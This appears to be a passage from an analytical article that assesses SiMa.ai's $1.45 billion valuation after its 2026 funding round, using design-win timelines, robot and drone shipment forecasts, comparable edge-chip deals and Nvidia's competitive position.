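SiMa.ai lists government among its markets and says it serves aerospace and defense. Drones are a good technical fit, because a drone with its own computer can keep operating when an enemy jams its radio link. Military buyers may also care less about the price of a module. But revenue would be modest unless orders were very large. A program that built 10,000 drones a year would bring in about $6 million at the 2025 price of the 32 GB module.

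### Why an order takes years to become revenue

Chip companies talk about "design wins," which means that a customer has chosen their chip for a future product. The customer then has to port its software, design a circuit board, test the product and build up production. Suppose a robot maker chooses Modalix at the beginning of 2027 and later sells 5,000 robots a year. At $1,499 for a development kit and $349 for a module, SiMa.ai would receive roughly this:

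| Year | What the robot maker is doing | What it buys | Revenue for SiMa.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Porting and testing | 20 development kits | $30,000 |
| 2028 | Building a pilot series | 200 modules | $70,000 |
| 2029 | Full production | 5,000 modules | $1.7 million |

Revenue from carmakers takes longer, since a carmaker usually chooses its main computer several years before the first car leaves the factory. When SiMa.ai raised $70 million in 2024, Kroeger said that it was talking to Indian carmakers but didn't expect revenue from those talks in the coming year, according to Outlook Business' *ML Firm SiMa.ai To Expand Talent Pool With $70 Million Funding*.

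SiMa.ai's work with Synopsys is also at an early stage. Synopsys (2024) announced the collaboration on car chips in December 2024. The first result, a "blueprint" for exploring chip designs and writing software before the chip exists, came almost 13 months later (*SiMa.ai Announces First Integrated Capability with Synopsys*, 2026). A carmaker that starts from this blueprint still has to design the chip, manufacture it and test it in a car.

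The wait reduces what an order is worth today. Suppose SiMa.ai wins a car contract at the beginning of 2027 that will bring in $20 million at the end of each year from 2030 to 2034. The company could announce it as a $100 million win. An investor who wants a return of 20 percent a year would value those payments at about $35 million at the beginning of 2027, before subtracting the cost of making the chips.

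### The $50 trillion market and the 145 million devices

Rangasayee's $50 trillion market figure repeats Nvidia's slogan. NVIDIA's *GTC 2025* (2025), a summary of its developer conference, had already called physical AI "a $50 trillion opportunity." According to Lichtenberg's *Jensen Huang on why 'agentic' will rewire a $50 trillion economy* (2026), Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, counts factories, warehouses, logistics networks, roads and cities in that figure, and called this economy essentially untouched by software. In the press release that Evertiq quotes, Rangasayee similarly describes the market as "largely untouched by modern innovation."

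Counterpoint's forecast is more useful because it counts machines. The firm expects manufacturers to ship 145 million robots, drones and self-driving vehicles from 2025 through 2035, an average of about 13 million a year. Connected World's *Fact of the Week* (2026) splits the total into roughly 59 million drones, 48 million robots and 38 million vehicles.

If every one of these machines carried a $349 module, the modules would cost $50.6 billion over the eleven years, or about 0.1 percent of the slogan's $50 trillion. Self-driving cars would need more powerful computers. If each vehicle's computer cost $3,000, the price of Nvidia's cheaper Thor module, the total would rise to about $151 billion, or 0.3 percent.

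The forecast leaves out some of SiMa.ai's possible customers. It counts only vehicles that can drive themselves, at least in certain areas, without a human ready to take over, which excludes ordinary cars with driver assistance. It also excludes consumer and military drones. ICT Business' *AI, Autonomy, Services to Unlock $125 Billion+ Opportunity in Drone Industry* gives Counterpoint's figures for drones of all kinds, which rise from 8 million a year in 2025 to more than 19 million in 2035. If growth is steady, the total over that period would be at least 140 million drones, more than twice the 59 million commercial ones. Many of the others are presumably consumer models too cheap to include a $349 module.

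Humanoid robots, the first market Rangasayee lists, will remain a small business for years. Counterpoint expects the total number installed to pass 100,000 by 2028. If each of those 100,000 robots had a $3,000 computer, the computers would have cost $300 million in total. The five companies that have installed the most are AGIBOT, Unitree, UBTECH, Leju and Tesla. The first four are Chinese, which could make it hard to sell them the 2028 chip if US export rules cover it, and Tesla designs its own chips.

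Nvidia says that other humanoid makers, Figure and Agility Robotics, already use its Isaac software to train their robots. That doesn't tie them to Nvidia's Jetson hardware, since they can export the trained models to other chips.

Market forecasts in dollars differ so much that they are almost useless here. MarketsandMarkets' *Physical AI Market* puts the market at $1.5 billion in 2026. Fortune Business Insights' *Physical AI Market* (2026) puts it at $33.4 billion in 2025, more than 22 times as much for an earlier year. Polaris Market Research's *Physical AI Market to Reach USD 27.74 Billion by 2034* (2026) puts it lower in 2034 than Fortune Business Insights does in 2025. The reports presumably count different things, such as whole machines in one and only their parts in another. Polaris also attributes 56 percent of demand in 2025 to carmakers, whose orders take the longest to become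 revenue.

### How many modules would support the price

A buyer of shares can skip the forecasts and ask how much SiMa.ai would have to sell. Investors often value a chip company at a multiple of its yearly revenue, so

modules per year = valuation ÷ (revenue multiple × price per module)

At ten times revenue, a $1.45 billion valuation requires sales of $145 million a year. The table uses SiMa.ai's 2025 module prices. Its last column assumes that a module with the 2028 chip will sell for $2,000, a third less than the cheaper Thor.

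| Revenue multiple | Revenue needed | Modules at $349 | Modules at $599 | Modules at $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $290 million | 831,000 | 484,000 | 145,000 |
| 10 | $145 million | 415,000 | 242,000 | 72,500 |
| 20 | $72.5 million | 208,000 | 121,000 | 36,000 |

Ten times annual revenue is a reasonable starting point. Ambarella, a listed company that makes AI chips for cameras and cars, had revenue of $285 million in its fiscal year to January 2025, and its market value was between eight and ten times that in mid-2025. A company growing much faster could be worth 20 times revenue, at least until its growth slows.

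Selling 415,000 modules a year would put SiMa.ai in about 3 percent of the machines in Counterpoint's forecast. It would need a larger share of the machines its module suits, because many of the others will need a far cheaper chip or a far more powerful one. Deloitte, whose forecast focuses mainly on industrial machines, expects companies to ship 1 million robots a year by 2030. If SiMa.ai sold modules only for those robots, it would have to supply more than two fifths of them. The module's price shouldn't be the obstacle, since $599 is less than 3 percent of the $21,000 in revenue per robot implied by Deloitte's $21 billion revenue forecast.

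The two versions of the growth claim imply 2025 revenue of either $20 million or $7 million. If revenue doubles every year, it will pass $145 million in 2028 from the higher figure and in 2030 from the lower one.

Annual revenue of $145 million would only justify the price investors have already paid, and they want a profit. For them to earn 25 percent a year, SiMa.ai would have to be worth $4.4 billion in September 2031, even if it never issued another share. At ten times revenue, that would require about $440 million in annual sales, which is 1.27 million of the $349 modules or about 221,000 of the $2,000 ones. The 2028 chip would make this much easier because each sale would bring in nearly six times as much.

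### What others have paid for edge-chip companies

On 9 September 2026, less than three weeks before SiMa.ai's announcement, the chip maker Analog Devices agreed to buy Alif Semiconductor for $1.35 billion. It will pay in cash when the deal closes and may pay up to $200 million more later (Analog Devices, 2026).

Analog Devices' deal to buy Alif helps SiMa.ai's investors because it shows that an established chip company will pay more than a billion dollars for a startup whose chips run AI inside devices. The price is also a more reliable measure of value than SiMa.ai's valuation, because Analog Devices is paying for all of Alif, while the Series C investors bought a tenth of SiMa.ai with a right to get their money back first.

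But the two companies make very different products. Alif makes microcontrollers, tiny processors that cost a few dollars and run small neural networks in devices such as doorbells and hearing aids, according to The Next Web's *Analog Devices will pay $1.35bn for edge AI chipmaker Alif Semiconductor*. A single successful product line can use millions of them. Alif hasn't published its revenue either, so outsiders can't calculate what multiple of revenue Analog Devices paid.

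The Next Web reads the possible extra payment as a sign of caution, with "a fifth of the value" held back until Alif performs. The correct fraction is 13 percent, or $200 million of a maximum $1.55 billion, and the rest of the price doesn't depend on Alif's future sales.

Electronic Design's *Analog Devices to Buy Edge Processor Startup for $1.35 Billion* gives Alif's total funding as more than $70 million. Alif's backers are therefore getting up to 19 times what they invested, while SiMa.ai's valuation is 2.9 times the $500 million it has raised. A sale of SiMa.ai at Alif's price would return the Series C investors' money without a profit.

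Prices for companies closer to SiMa.ai are less encouraging:

| Company | What it makes | Event | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinara | AI accelerators for devices | Sale to NXP, agreed February 2025 | $307 million |
| Blaize | AI chips for cameras and other devices | Stock-market listing, January 2025 | $1.2 billion |
| Hailo | AI accelerators for devices | $120 million round, April 2024 | About $1.2 billion (reported) |
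| Alif | Microcontrollers with AI | Sale to Analog Devices, agreed September 2026 | $1.35 billion, plus up to $200 million |
| SiMa.ai | AI systems-on-chip for devices | $150 million round, September 2026 | $1.45 billion |

Kinara is the most worrying comparison. It made low-power accelerators for many of the same uses, and NXP, which already sells chips to carmakers and factories, bought it for about a fifth of SiMa.ai's valuation. SiMa.ai's product is more complete because its chip can run the whole application, but a buyer like NXP has its own processor cores and might not pay much extra for that.

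A company's valuation can fall quickly once anyone can trade its shares. Blaize went public by merging with a listed shell company that had raised money to buy a business, and its shares lost more than half their value within months. SiMa.ai's shares aren't publicly traded, so public investors haven't tested its valuation.

Larger companies are still interested in this market. The Next Web mentions that Qualcomm bought Edge Impulse, which makes software for AI on small devices, and that Samsung has backed Axelera, a Dutch maker of AI accelerators.

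Investors value data-center chip startups much more highly than SiMa.ai. Deutscher (2026), in *Inference chip startup SambaNova valued at $11B in $1B funding round*, reported a valuation more than seven times SiMa.ai's. Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Backed D-Matrix Hits $2 Billion Value as Qatar Invests* gives d-Matrix's total funding as $450 million, slightly less than SiMa.ai's, yet investors valued d-Matrix at over a third more. The gap doesn't show that SiMa.ai is undervalued, because much of it is probably explained by data-center customers buying expensive chips in bulk and being able to install them within months.

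### How much Nvidia has at stake

Cars and robots are a tiny part of Nvidia's business. In its fiscal year to January 2026, the company reported revenue of about $2.3 billion from cars and robotics and about $194 billion from data centers. GamesBeat's *Nvidia believes physical AI systems are a $50 trillion market opportunity*, from a 2025 conference in Paris, says the automotive business should reach $5 billion that year, but that figure presumably includes the data-center chips that carmakers buy to train their models.

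If SiMa.ai reached $145 million in annual sales and took all of it from Nvidia, Nvidia would lose 6 percent of its car and robot revenue, an amount its data center business earned in under seven hours.

That makes a price war unlikely but possible. Nvidia could halve the price of its small Jetson modules with little effect on its earnings. Instead, it raised prices in July 2026, so it evidently wasn't worried about losing customers to cheaper chips. Nexithon Technologies' *SiMa.ai's $150M Series C at $1.45B* (2026) says that Nvidia "keeps compressing the price of mid-range inference." This seems to conflict with the price rise, although customers may still get more computing power per dollar with newer modules.

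Nvidia is more likely to defend the market with new products and software. It announced a faster Orin Nano a month before SiMa.ai's round, and Dotson describes its coming T2000 and T3000 modules as suited to robot arms and heavy delivery drones. Counterpoint calls Nvidia's approach a "data center-to-edge strategy," in which a customer trains a robot on Nvidia's large chips, tests it in Nvidia's simulator and runs it on a Jetson. Jetson helps sell Nvidia's other products, so Nvidia has reason to keep it good even if the modules earn little.

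A customer that switches from Jetson to Modalix can still train its models on Nvidia's chips, and most of the money Nvidia makes from such a customer comes from training. Nvidia therefore has little reason to single out SiMa.ai. Qualcomm may be the more dangerous rival. Counterpoint describes Qualcomm's strategy as combining power-efficient AI with wireless connections for robots and drones, which is close to SiMa.ai's own pitch, and Qualcomm already has about a fifth of the edge AI market.

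### Why investors might pay it anyway

The basic argument for backing companies like SiMa.ai, given by The Information, is that many future uses of AI won't need the computing power of a data center. SiMa.ai has also brought two working chips to market on a fairly small budget and sells a module that fits Nvidia's connector, and a rival has just raised its prices. Those facts make a better argument than the claim by Scott Darling of Dell Technologies Capital, in a press release carried by Evertiq, that the company is "shattering" the tradeoff between performance and power. The measurements don't support a claim that strong.

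Skeptics can accept all of this and still think the shares are too expensive. Nexithon Technologies is mostly favorable to the company but calls timing the open risk, because design wins in cars and robots take years to produce revenue. SiMa.ai said in August 2025 that it would spend part of its previous round on "go-to-market operations" (*SiMa.ai Raises $85M to Scale Physical AI, Bringing Total Funding to $355M*). A year later it still announced no revenue figure or large order, either of which would have made the new price easier to defend.

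The price can make sense even to an investor who thinks SiMa.ai will probably fail. Suppose an investor wants an average return of 20 percent a year for five years, which means the company has to be worth an average of $3.6 billion across the possible outcomes. Suppose also that SiMa.ai either sells for $307 million, as Kinara did, or becomes worth $10 billion. The price is then fair if the chance of the better outcome is about 34 percent. For the Series C investors, the right to be repaid first lowers that to around 30 percent. If the better outcome is worth only $5 billion, the required chance is 70 percent without counting that right.

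A $10 billion company valued at ten times revenue would sell $1 billion of chips a year. That is 2.9 million modules at $349 or 500,000 at $2,000. The $1.45 billion valuation is too high for someone who expects SiMa.ai to remain a supplier of small modules for cameras and light drones, but it makes more sense if they expect the 2028 chip to win a substantial share of larger robots and cars.
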